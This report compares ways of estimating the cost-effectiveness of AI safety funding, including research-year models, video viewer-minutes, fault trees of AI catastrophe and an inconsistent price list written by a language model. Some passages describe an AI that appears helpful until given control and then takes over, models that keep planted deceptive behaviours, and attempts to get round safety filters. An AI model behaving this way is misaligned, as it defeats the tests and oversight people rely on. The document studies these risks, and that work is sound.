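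The figure of 29,000 is a poor guide to how to spend $1 million. That sum would pay for about 190 such socials, but there are far fewer leading conferences to hold them at, and a second social at the same conference would attract many of the same people. Even a donor who accepts that small events are good value would therefore need to spend nearly all of the money on something else. The center also expects socials to scale much less well than workshops and prizes, and suggests that a funder with a large budget run several programmes at once.

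### Present and future research

According to the Center for AI Safety, explicit models help an organisation think through its own choices. They also help organisations that disagree find out what they disagree about and how much it matters. The Center's example is the timing of research.

The center justifies its 20 per cent discount rate by arguing that new research topics often grow exponentially at first, so people who start early have more influence. For instance, it thinks interpretability might have 20 per cent more researchers if work on it had begun a year earlier. It finds a 30 per cent rate plausible too, and notes that short timelines would also justify a higher rate.

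Other people think the most useful safety research must wait for more advanced models and better concepts. The center replies that even the language models of 2023 showed forms of deception and power-seeking, and that benchmarks and evaluations remain useful when AI systems change. It admits that its view is not a consensus.

The disagreement matters most for students, because someone now in the third year of university would finish a doctorate in roughly eight years. Research that starts then is worth only a sixth as much as research now if its value falls by 20 per cent a year, but more than four times as much if its value rises by 20 per cent a year, so the two views differ by a factor of about 26.

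The undergraduate stipends rank ahead of the Trojan Detection Challenge until the center adjusts for delay, productivity and people leaving the field. The adjustments reduce the estimate for the stipends from about 18,000 research years per $1 million to 340, and the estimate for the challenge from 5,500 to 390. The center adds the adjustments one at a time and attributes most of the fall to the discount for delay. The social ranks well ahead of both programmes before and after the adjustments. Among the student programmes, the student group ranks joint last at very low discount rates and first at very high ones. It ranks first at high rates because some of its members are already doctoral students.

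A constant discount rate also understates how much a very short timeline matters. If transformative AI arrives in five years, research that a school pupil would begin in ten years cannot help prevent a catastrophe before then, but the model still assigns it about a tenth of the value it would have if done today.

Beliefs about which topics are relevant can change the results even more than beliefs about timing. According to the Center for AI Safety, two plausible views of relevance can lead to estimates that differ more than a thousandfold. The models also leave out some effects, such as interactions between programmes and what organisers learn by running them. The center calls its analysis a starting point for discussion and asks people who disagree with it to publish their own models.

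### Minutes of viewing per dollar

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of videos in roughly the way the center had for events. They hoped it would be a first step towards a "GiveWell for AI safety", and began with videos partly because view counts are public. Videos are also among the most popular projects on Manifund, and Chen wanted better estimates of the impact of what it funds.

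Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute: viewing time multiplied by weights for audience, fidelity and message. Abramovitch wrote a script to collect view counts and video lengths from YouTube. Where creators didn't send him better data, he assumed that people watch 33 per cent of a video. He put the cost of one video by AI in Context, 80,000 Hours' channel, at about $126,000, and the cost of everything on AI Species, Drew Spartz's channel, at $200,000. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, had spent $4.4 million.

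The best results came from AI Species, from the interview podcast Cognitive Revolution and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, or two and a half to five hours. Abramovitch and Chen compared this with simpler ways to buy attention:

- Paying people the average global income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.
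- Promoting existing videos through YouTube advertisements would buy about 8.
- A Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8, or 24 after giving its mostly American audience three times the weight of an average person.

Since these three figures leave out the cost of making the video, the channels look even better by comparison.

The podcast Cognitive Revolution shows a weakness in how the method treats income. It had cost about $750,000 and earned about $500,000 from sponsors and advertisements, so Abramovitch and Chen divided its viewing time by the remaining $250,000. If it had earned $700,000, the same videos would have seemed five times as cost-effective, and if it had earned its full cost, the result would have been infinite. Abramovitch concedes that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his formulas. A donation to a channel that can pay for itself might not produce any extra viewing,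 even though the channel may well be excellent.

Large channels with other aims were also hard to assess. Chen wanted to include Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer whose podcast reaches many influential people, but Abramovitch thought too few of his episodes were about AI safety, and they left him out. They included the Future of Life Institute and counted 17 million views for its podcast, but that was the total for the institute's whole channel. About 12 million of those views came from three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. A donor interested in AI safety would have to decide what share of such a channel's views and costs to count, and her choice could easily affect the estimate more than anything in the data.

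### Where the weights came from

Abramovitch expects most channels to have an audience weight between 1 and 10, where 1 stands for an average person. He and Chen considered using income as a rough guide, which would give the average American a weight of about 7. They rejected this because it was too controversial and didn't quite measure what they wanted, since they would rather reach a poor computer science student than a better-paid property developer. Abramovitch instead based the weights on watching many of the videos, discussions with Chen and an informal survey.

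For the survey, Abramovitch asked roughly 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Robert Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, compared with 4 for Rational Animations. But he found nearly all of the respondents around one San Francisco venue and a weekly gathering, and he accepts that this biased the answers towards people close to AI safety. Such a survey can show whom people in the field watch, but it gives little information about the rest of a channel's audience.

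In a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's article, Michaël Trazzi objected that Miles came to mind first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber. Trazzi had a stake in the ranking, which included his interview channel and his TikTok clips. Abramovitch was not impartial either, because he had publicly criticised the funding of Trazzi's work on Manifund, although he denied choosing weights to make that work look worse.

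Trazzi's best example was an interview that appeared on both his own channel and Cognitive Revolution. The content was the same, but a minute on Cognitive Revolution counted for about twelve times as much as a minute on his channel. The audiences may differ, but he doubted they differed by that much.

The estimate for the TikTok clips depends heavily on the disputed weights. Trazzi corrected a viewing-time figure that was about ten times too low, which raised the estimate for his clips to 160 unweighted viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch gave them a combined weight of 0.1, because he thought short clips reach a worse audience and convey a message poorly. Trazzi proposed 1.0, arguing that most of the viewing came from clips of two to four minutes and that most of his viewers were over 35.

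160 × 0.1 = 16 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar

160 × 1.0 = 160 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar

The clips are only slightly better than paying strangers to watch under Abramovitch's weight, but they match the good channels under Trazzi's. Neither weight is based on measurements of what viewers understood or did, so a donor with no opinion about TikTok can't tell which result to use.

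Abramovitch answered that people should copy his spreadsheet and enter their own weights. Chen added that they were more confident in the relative rankings than in the value of a single quality-adjusted minute. But the choice of weights can change the ranking, because each channel has its own weights, whereas a shared discount rate would cancel out.

### Does the hundredth minute count as much as the first?

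The formula treats one person watching for an hour as equal to thirty people watching for two minutes. Dickens, who ran the 2025 search for neglected projects, objected that a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. He used the original data to recalculate the ranking by views per dollar. Seven of his results appear here with the costs that Abramovitch and Chen counted.

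| Channel | Cost counted | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | $24,000 | 217 |
| AI in Context | $126,000 | 36 |
| AI Species | $200,000 | 35 |
| Future of Life Institute | $500,000 | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | $250,000 after income | 23 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | 7 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 |

Counting views puts the TikTok clips far ahead, but almost certainly favours them too much, because a view can last a few seconds. Abramovitch asked when anyone had last acted on a video shorter than a minute. He thought the value per minute falls only slightly with longer viewing, and said he would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. This implies that an hour is worth at least 17 to 20 two-minute views, whereas the formula assumes 30.

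As evidence, Spartz noted that advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video. Short clips presumably sell less. His channel makes long videos and was near the top of the ranking, so he had a reason to prefer this measure. Sponsors also want to sell products, and a clip that sells nothing could still introduce someone to AI risk.

### Watching and acting

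One commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of bednets a charity hands out, rather than the number of malaria cases it prevents. Abramovitch agreed that donors really want to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government, and considered viewing time an imperfect proxy for these.

Trazzi gave an example in which a video with far fewer views led to more emails. The YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video that urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with the campaign group ControlAI had 1.4 million views but, as far as Trazzi could learn from the people involved, led to many fewer emails. He therefore proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks.

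His measure would suit a campaign for a law, but it would favour videos that ask for something quick. Sending an email can take less than a minute, while Abramovitch thinks a career change often takes one to three years of exposure to the ideas. A video that started someone towards a career change would get no credit if the evaluator counted only clicks in the first week.

Surveys can measure changes of mind more directly. The Existential Risk Observatory, which publicises AI risk mostly through traditional media, asked people for their views before and after they saw an article or video. Its founder reports that on average 22 per cent came to see AI as an existential risk and still did later. He used this rate to estimate that the group had changed 1.8 million minds, but he thinks the audience figures behind that total may be too high. People in a survey also pay closer attention than someone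 leafing through a newspaper, so the rate may not apply to ordinary readers.

### How much is an hour of video worth?

80,000 Hours published its own account of the video channel AI in Context in December 2025. The channel had released two long videos that year. The first told the story of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes humans, and the second was about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

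80,000 Hours guessed that an hour of viewing is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be in its target audience and are probably less attentive, but more of them would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. The last two rows of the table apply that range to the cost of each video.

| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
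|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost of the equivalent of one reading hour, at 1/3 | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| Cost of the equivalent of one reading hour, at 1/300 | $33 | $117 |

Suppose a donor could instead pay $10 (an invented price) for an hour of reading. The *AI 2027* video is 30 times as cost-effective as reading at one end of the range, and less than a third as cost-effective at the other. The two are equally cost-effective if a viewing hour is worth about one ninetieth of a reading hour, which is well inside the range. 80,000 Hours did not need a more precise answer for its own purposes, because even the most pessimistic value compared well with other programmes it considers worthwhile.

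Both videos were also far more popular than planned. 80,000 Hours had expected the first to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. At 50,000 views of the same average length, it would have cost about $20 per hour watched instead of $0.11. The published figures come from channels that found an audience, but a donor considering a new channel would need an average that also includes channels that didn't.

The host of Doom Debates, another channel in Abramovitch and Chen's ranking, made nearly the opposite complaint, that measuring past viewing undervalues young channels that may grow enormously. Abramovitch replied that every creator would argue that their channel will grow rapidly, and preferred to count what had already happened. That is sensible for judging past work, but a donor is paying for future videos and has to estimate the chances of both a hit and a flop.

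### From videos to fellowships

Chen had suggested running a programme for video makers at Mox, which later advertised a paid three-month fellowship for twenty people starting out in AI safety communication. Mox promoted the fellowship by saying that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields "approximately 120 viewer minutes". If that figure comes from channels that already have an audience, it is weak evidence of how well twenty beginners will do.

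Suppose the fellowship costs $600,000, or $30,000 per person. To reach 120 minutes per dollar, the fellows would have to bring in 72 million viewer-minutes. If each fellow made one video with 50,000 views of about nine minutes, the total would be 9 million, an eighth of what is needed. A single success on the scale of the *AI 2027* video would bring in 84 million, more than the whole target. The fellowship's value therefore depends mostly on whether it raises the chance of a rare hit, and only videos that the fellows would not have made anyway count towards that value.

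Abramovitch and Chen plan to extend their comparison to policy work, research and training programmes such as MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers. Viewing time can't be the common unit for these, but career changes might work for several of them. The Center for AI Safety's assumptions imply that an average scientist who moves now from an irrelevant topic to one ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness adds about 45 research years over a career. The baseline scientist yields 170 research years per $1 million, so a channel, course or fellowship that costs $1 million has to produce about four such moves to match that figure.

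Abramovitch estimated that ten years of Miles's videos had cost $1 million. He asked only about 50 people, and three credited the videos with their careers, so Miles's channel quite plausibly did better than the baseline. Beating the baseline is harder than it looks, however, because some of these people may not be research scientists, some might have entered the field anyway, and a viewer who starts research five years after watching counts for only a third as much. Surveying new safety researchers about what brought them into the field, and how long it took, would help to settle the question for videos and provide the same evidence about courses, events and fellowships.

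## Can a model reach all the way to catastrophic risk?

Extending a model from research years and viewing time to the probability of catastrophe requires estimates for events that have never happened. A few people have built models that do this fully or partly. Their arithmetic is mostly easy to check, and the results usually depend on two or three inputs, so the sources of those inputs matter a great deal.

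### Mapping the routes to catastrophe

Engineers who study nuclear power plants use fault trees, diagrams that start from an accident and work backwards to its causes. Logic gates join the causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it have to occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their model, ASI-PATH, people build a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself until it could dominate the world. A catastrophe requires six conditions, all of which must hold:

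- self-improvement can in fact produce ASI
- somebody creates a seed AI
- attempts to contain it fail
- people's attempts to give it safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum use influence diagrams to add interventions. In these diagrams, arrows run from each factor to whatever it affects, and some boxes stand for decisions instead of chance events. They include five interventions: having boards review risky research, supporting safety research, enhancing human abilities, building restrictions into an AI (such as letting it only answer questions), and using some AIs to hold others in check. The last three act on containment.

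Each condition in ASI-PATH is either true or false. Barrett and Baum left out probabilities because estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. As an invented example of what the structure could do with probabilities, suppose the first condition is 80 per cent likely, the next three are each 50 per cent likely if the earlier ones hold, and the last two are certain.

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10 per cent

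If better confinement lowers the chance that containment fails from 50 to 49 per cent, the risk of catastrophe falls from 10 to 9.8 per cent, or by 20 basis points. With AND gates, cutting any one condition's probability by a fiftieth cuts the whole risk by a fiftieth. The choice between interventions therefore depends on how much a dollar reduces each condition's probability, which can't be read from the tree.

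OR gates behave differently because any one input is enough to cause the outcome. If two companies each have an independent 6 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, the total risk is 11.6 per cent, and making one company perfectly safe still leaves 6 per cent.

Even without numbers, the tree helps a planner notice that an intervention may both reduce and increase risk. Enhanced humans might keep up with AI and help to contain it, but Barrett and Baum point out that enhanced humans might also build an unsafe AI. The tree covers only self-improving AI that takes control from humanity. A donor who used it to rank projects would give no credit to a project that prevented an engineered pandemic, however good that project was.

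### Pricing scenarios that nobody has seen

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, doubt that anyone can yet list all the branches of such a tree. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to know how often a drug causes it, but no one has yet imagined many of the harms that the most advanced AI could cause.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. As an example of the second step, they cite the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which in 2024 asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but insurers can estimate the losses because they know what they cover nearby.

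In the simplest version of their mathematics, catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate and each causes a random loss:

expected loss per year = events per year × average loss per event

Underwriters could use this to value a safeguard by pricing the same scenario with and without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost $40 billion. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If a safeguard lowers the chance to 1 in 250, the expected loss falls to $160 million, so the safeguard is worth $40 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues want scenarios to describe what might limit the harm, which would help underwriters set the second price. But the 1 in 250 would still be a judgement, with no history of claims to check it against. The method also suits power cuts better than human extinction,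 because no insurer has a loss figure for extinction.

In late 2025, the non-profit SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks, with inputs tied more closely to measurements. It split each attack into steps and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, used their judgement to translate AI systems' measured scores on hacking benchmarks into estimates of those quantities.

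SaferAI's models estimate the harm that AI adds. To estimate how much of that harm a safeguard would prevent, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking, someone would have to estimate the same steps again with the safeguard in place. Benchmarks of AI capabilities give little information about how often attackers would get past the filter.

Experiments can sometimes measure a link directly. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a RAND exercise in which researchers playing terrorists planned a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. RAND published the exercise in 2024, and AI systems have improved so much since then that a quantitative model built today can't simply use its result.

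### Aligning AI in general, or aligning it to animals

In 2025, Dickens argued that work on making AI good for animals was probably a better use of the next dollar than AI safety in general, because it received much less money. In March 2026 he replaced that short argument with a quantitative model. It compares work on alignment, defined as getting a superintelligent AI to pursue any chosen goal without killing everyone, with work on making sure that an aligned AI is good for animals. The latter helps only if somebody solves alignment and the solution isn't already good for animals.

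| Input | Dickens's value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of solving alignment | $1 billion to $1 trillion, with a 75% chance that it exceeds $32 billion | His judgement |
| Chance that somebody solves alignment | 12% | The chance that total investment exceeds the cost |
| How many times cheaper the animal problem is | 3 to 30 | Intuition |
| Field-building multiplier for animal work | 1 to 10 | Intuition |
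| Chance that aligned AI is good for animals by default | 70% | Two theoretical arguments |
| How bad the bad outcome is, if the good one is worth 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | An assumption that the good outcome would be optimised for flourishing |

The field-building multiplier reflects the idea that early work on a small problem attracts more people to it. Dickens gave general alignment no multiplier because it is already well known. His arguments for the 70 per cent are that a robustly aligned AI would have to generalise from human values, including compassion, and that it would probably change the earth so much that wild animals would no longer suffer.

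The model assumes that the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to the cost of solving the problem. The very wide range for the cost of alignment therefore cancels out, except that it helps determine the 12 per cent. Anyone can roughly reproduce the first result by multiplying the remaining inputs. If the ranges are lognormal, the mean of 3 to 30 is about 12.1 and the mean of 1 to 10 is about 4.0.

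12.1 × 4.0 × 0.12 × 0.30 ≈ 1.7

Dickens estimates that a dollar spent on the animal problem buys 1.7 times as much progress as a dollar spent on alignment, after allowing for the chance that the progress turns out to be useless. But progress on the two problems isn't worth the same, so he also compared them on animal welfare alone. Alignment work can help animals too, because he gives aligned AI a 70 per cent chance of being good for them. On this measure, the animal work is 2.7 times as good, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.34 to 7.9. He left out the benefits of alignment to humans, which someone choosing between the two would have to add.

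The interval comes almost entirely from the two ranges that Dickens set by intuition, the relative cost and the multiplier. He entered the 12 and 70 per cent figures as single numbers, so his doubts about them don't widen the interval. The results below show how much the inputs matter. Dickens reported the first two, and the others come from the same arithmetic.

| Inputs | Value of animal work relative to alignment work, counting only animals |
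|---|---|
| Dickens's values | 2.7 |
| No field-building effect | 0.7 |
| 20% chance of solving alignment | 4.4 |
| 80% chance that aligned AI is good for animals by default | 1.5 |
| 50% for both of those chances | 27 |
| Bad outcome as bad as the good one is good | 9 |

Two of these changes use numbers that Dickens found reasonable. He said he would probably put the chance of solving alignment closer to 20 per cent, and he had used 80 per cent for the chance of a good default in 2025.

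The row with 50 per cent for both chances represents a different worldview from Dickens's. He doubts that today's leading alignment methods will work or that they would be good for animals by default. If alignment succeeds, he expects it to happen by another route that is better for animals, so he paired a low chance of success with a high chance of a good default. Someone who shares his view of what today's methods would mean for animals, but expects them to succeed, should raise the first chance and lower the second, which increases the ratio tenfold. Dickens acknowledged this correlation but treated the inputs as independent.

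Dickens was most uncertain about how bad the bad outcome would be. A future that spread wild-animal suffering across the universe could justify a value of 100 or more instead of 0.1. Above about 2.3, a 30 per cent chance of the bad outcome outweighs a 70 per cent chance of the good one. Aligning AI would then be bad for animals in expectation, and a ratio between the two kinds of work would be meaningless. The model also treats misaligned AI as neither good nor bad for animals, although he thinks it might improve on the present if it wiped out wild animals and so ended their suffering.

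Dickens wrote an outline, had software turn it into Squiggle code and corrected the code by hand, but he chose all the values himself. He thought the default result matched what he would have guessed without any calculation. This is weak support for the result, since he based the inputs on the same intuitions. The model did give him a reason to doubt that animal work is dramatically better than alignment work.

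He also concluded that campaigning for a pause in AI development is better than either alignment research or animal work. He already believed that such campaigns beat marginal alignment research, and he now had no strong evidence that animal work beats alignment research by much. The conclusion doesn't follow from this alone. If animal work is 2.7 times as good as alignment research, a pause campaign has to be more than 2.7 times as good as alignment research to come first, and the model contains no estimate for pause campaigns.

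### Lobbying, protests and letters

Dickens has also made rougher comparisons within political work. In the landscape report, he wrote that talking to policymakers looked more cost-effective than public protests, but warned that he was calculating on the back of "a very small envelope". The strongest evidence he had found on protests concerned nationwide movements, whereas protests about AI are small. Comparing the two requires at least an estimate of how much each shifts policy, and he had no direct measurement of that for AI.

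A model of messages to legislators is based on better evidence. Dickens drew on randomised experiments, surveys of legislators and observational studies for *Writing Your Representatives*. All of them suggested that messaging campaigns work, though he considered none of the evidence strong. He estimated that it takes 17,000 messages to change the outcome of a vote in Michigan's state legislature.

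Calculating the cost of reducing catastrophic risk also requires an estimate of how much the bill would lower that risk. Suppose each message costs $5 to generate, so a changed vote costs $85,000. If the bill would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 basis points, the campaign costs $850,000 per basis point. If the bill would lower it by 0.001 basis points, the cost is $85 million per basis point. Studies of lobbying can narrow the estimated cost of a changed vote, but they don't measure how a state law affects the risk of extinction.

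The estimates had some influence on where Dickens gave money. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he still preferred political advocacy to protests in the abstract, but planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests. Real advocacy groups were harder to evaluate than the ideal one he had in mind, and they were less neglected. Based on his model, he thought PauseAI US's letter-writing campaigns might be the most important thing it does.

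In 2021, Sempere tried to evaluate whole organisations that aim to improve the long-run future, including 80,000 Hours and LessWrong. For each one, he set out the questions to answer in order to estimate its impact, and answered some of them. He did not produce figures that could rank the organisations. Ranking them would have required numbers for the remaining uncertainties and a common unit for outputs as different as career advice and an online forum.

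### A price list written by a language model

Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Intervention Effectiveness Matrix*, last edited in February 2026, offers a finished ranking. It gives the cost of a 1 per cent reduction in risk for six kinds of work, from $0.5 million to $40 million, and recommends how to redistribute the field's money.

The wiki is one person's experiment, somewhere between a personal project and a public reference work. Its creator says openly that language models write all of it, mainly through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and that a basic page costs about $3 to $6. The creator also warns that any percentage without a citation may well be Claude's guess. Readers who reach the matrix from a search engine may never see that warning. The matrix page describes its estimates as derived from empirical research and expert elicitation, and labels some of them "High" confidence.

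In every row, the listed cost per percentage point differs from the annual cost divided by the reduction it is supposed to buy.

| Kind of work | Annual cost | Risk reduction | Printed cost per 1% | Cost divided by reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | over $100 million | 5–15% | $13–40 million | over $6.7–20 million |
| Interpretability | $12 million | 15–30% | $1.7–3.5 million | $0.4–0.8 million |
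| Tests of dangerous capabilities | $10 million | 10–25% | $1.6–4 million | $0.4–1 million |
| AI control | $10 million | 20–40% | $1.25–0.5 million | $0.25–0.5 million |
| Governance research | $18 million | 5–20% | $1.9–3.6 million | $0.9–3.6 million |
| Red-teaming | $13 million | 10–20% | $1.15–2.3 million | $0.65–1.3 million |

RLHF trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, AI control aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, and red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The printed figures for interpretability would be right if the work cost $52 million a year, the amount in the page's summary. The page's conclusion is that control and interpretability offer the best returns. The recalculated column supports this, but in the printed column red-teaming is cheaper than interpretability.

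Other figures on the page are also inconsistent. The summary puts RLHF at 40 per cent of 2024 funding, or more than $400 million, but a table further down gives $18 million. The summary rates control as 70 to 80 per cent effective, while the table of costs rates it as 20 to 40 per cent effective. The page recommends moving over $100 million a year out of RLHF, which is more than five times the $18 million in the table. It also recommends keeping capability tests at their "current level" of 15 per cent, just after giving the current level as 25 per cent.

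Even with the division done correctly, the comparison wouldn't work, because the figures refer to different risks. The 5 to 15 per cent for RLHF is a reduction in misuse, the figure for interpretability concerns deception and misalignment, and the one for governance research concerns "structural" risks such as the concentration of power. The page doesn't give the probabilities or severities needed to convert them into a shared unit. The costs are also averages over everything a field spends in a year, so even if they were accurate, they wouldn't show what the next dollar achieves.

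Longterm Wiki links to real research, including a finding that standard training methods can fail to remove hidden behaviours planted in a model. This is a good reason to doubt that RLHF prevents deception, but it doesn't imply the page's figure of a 10 per cent reduction in deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while keeping other aims. The page has a rigour score of 7, although its list of sources is empty and its to-do list still includes completing the sections on quantitative analysis and limitations.

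Dickens's model also rests largely on guesses, but he said which inputs he guessed and why, and his published results agree with one another closely enough for a reader to reconstruct the formula. Nobody can reconstruct a formula for the matrix, so a donor can't correct it by entering better numbers.

### What to pay, and whose forecasts to use

Economists ask how much a society should be willing to pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. US government agencies value preventing one expected death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person. In 2025 the economist Charles Jones used this kind of reasoning to argue that spending several per cent of national income a year on reducing AI risk could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

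That last condition is the one a donor needs help with. Jones's models show what a given reduction in risk is worth, but they rely on an assumption about how much reduction money buys. Doubling the value placed on a life doubles the value of every intervention, so their ranking stays the same. A large willingness to pay therefore supports a bigger budget but doesn't help a donor choose between funding the drafting of laws and funding alignment research.

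Matt Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, built a model in 2023 that compares the benefits of science in general with its catastrophic risks. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also enable somebody to engineer a far deadlier pandemic sooner. Clancy estimated the benefits from historical trends. He based the risks on a forecasting tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, had estimated the chance of such pandemics.

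The returns to science were strongly positive when the model excluded the possibility that civilisation ends. When it included that possibility, the result depended on how much weight is given to the long-run future and on which forecasters are believed. The experts put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen about a hundred times as high as the superforecasters did.

Suppose, to simplify, that speeding up science for a year raises the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points according to the experts and by 0.0001 percentage points according to the superforecasters. On the experts' figure, the speed-up does more harm than good for anyone who values the future at more than 10,000 times the year's benefits. On the superforecasters' figure, the threshold is a million times. Anyone whose valuation falls between these thresholds will reach opposite conclusions depending on which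 forecast they use, and better data on the benefits of science would not help them decide which group to trust.

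## Why is the impact of an intervention so hard to quantify?

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone had published estimates of how much a $10 million donation to a given organisation would lower the risk of extinction from AI. Dickens replied that nobody could estimate this with anything like GiveWell's rigour. Someone could produce a very rough figure by making up the most uncertain inputs, he said, but readers would disagree about those inputs, and changing them would change the result radically. He still thought such estimates were underrated. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda thought the project was doomed unless each estimate stated the worldview behind it. According to another reply, Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, does use cost-effectiveness estimates.

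Several separate difficulties lie behind these answers, and they don't all call for the same response.

| Difficulty | What a modeller can do about it |
|---|---|
| The outcome happens once or never | Admit it and measure something else |
| Proxies can come apart from risk | Reduce it by testing whether the proxy predicts what it should |
| Others might have done the work anyway | Reduce it by studying what others did |
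| The work might do harm | Reduce it for early effects, admit it for later ones |
| Interventions affect one another | Work around it by modelling packages |
| Conditions change quickly | Work around it with short models and frequent updates |
| Results depend on values | Work around it by letting readers supply the values |

### A catastrophe happens once or never

There is only one world, so nobody can compare the rate of AI catastrophes with and without a project. Seeing whether a catastrophe happens also provides almost no evidence about whether the project worked. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a project lowered the risk from 10 to 9.9 per cent and a 50 per cent chance that it did nothing. If no catastrophe happens, she should raise her confidence that the project worked only to about 50.03 per cent.

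Effects on rare outcomes are hard to measure even in global health. *Effectiveness of Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention in Children under Ten Years of Age* (Cissé, Ba and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in Senegal in which health workers gave children about 780,000 preventive treatments over three years. Confirmed malaria cases fell by 60 per cent, but deaths were so rare that the results were consistent with anything from a 32 per cent fall in mortality to a 20 per cent rise. A comment on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* argues that if estimates are this hard in global health, where feedback is much clearer, people should be even more sceptical of very high estimates in AI safety.

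Malaria cases are a good proxy for child deaths because doctors have long known that malaria kills children. AI safety has no comparable evidence linking its proxies to catastrophe. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky says that the field now has many projects with measurable outcomes, and he lists 39 that excite him. He works at Anthropic and has a large financial stake in it through his wife, who co-founded the company. His claim about measurable outcomes is plausible for a project's immediate goal, since a team can measure how often its filter blocks attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

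In the same interview, however, Karnofsky describes an AI whose best strategy for taking over is to be helpful and harmless until people have put it in charge of nearly everything. It would do well on every test of its behaviour, but the risk would be no lower. Dickens similarly worries that a model might score well on the animal-welfare benchmarks he recommends without having reliably adopted the values they test for. The disputes over viewing time concern a milder version of this problem.

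Researchers can at least test a proxy on cases where they know the answer. One of Karnofsky's 39 projects is to train deceptive models on purpose and study how to detect them. If a detection method catches 90 per cent of these models, a clean result becomes stronger evidence that a model isn't deceptive. It may still be weak evidence about a future system that became deceptive in some other way.

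### Would somebody else have done it?

The best-known dispute about counterfactuals in AI safety concerns RLHF, the method of training a model on people's ratings. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it also made chatbots more useful and therefore more profitable. Paul Christiano, one of its pioneers, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that others would increasingly have developed it anyway. He also thought the expertise would help with later safety methods, even very different ones.

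A commenter on Christiano's essay disagreed strongly. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the general defence that such work matters little if others would soon do the same.

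If other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway, developing it early did less harm but also less good, because the only effect was to have it sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety method lowers the risk by 1 basis point for each year in which companies use it. Researchers who bring it forward by two years deserve credit for 2 basis points, but only for half a basis point if they bring it forward by six months. A commenter on Christiano's essay thought timing was the best argument that the work had achieved little. Most of the follow-up methods worked poorly on GPT-3 and only began to work on later models, so researchers could have waited until others took them up.

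*When is AI safety research harmful* suggests that highly theoretical safety research adds more than empirical research does, because somebody else is less likely to do it. Funders could check such claims by recording how long it takes a second group to publish the same result independently, or by following up the projects they turned down to see how many went ahead. Neither check is perfect, since the rejected projects are probably weaker on average, but both would be better than asking applicants what would happen without the grant.

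### When the sign is unknown

With RLHF, people disagree about whether the work reduced the risk at all. Other safety work raises the same doubt, and so does advocacy.

Advocates may persuade people that AI is powerful without persuading them that it is dangerous. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (2026) notes that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Dickens responds that advocates should stress that misaligned AI is dangerous no matter who builds it.

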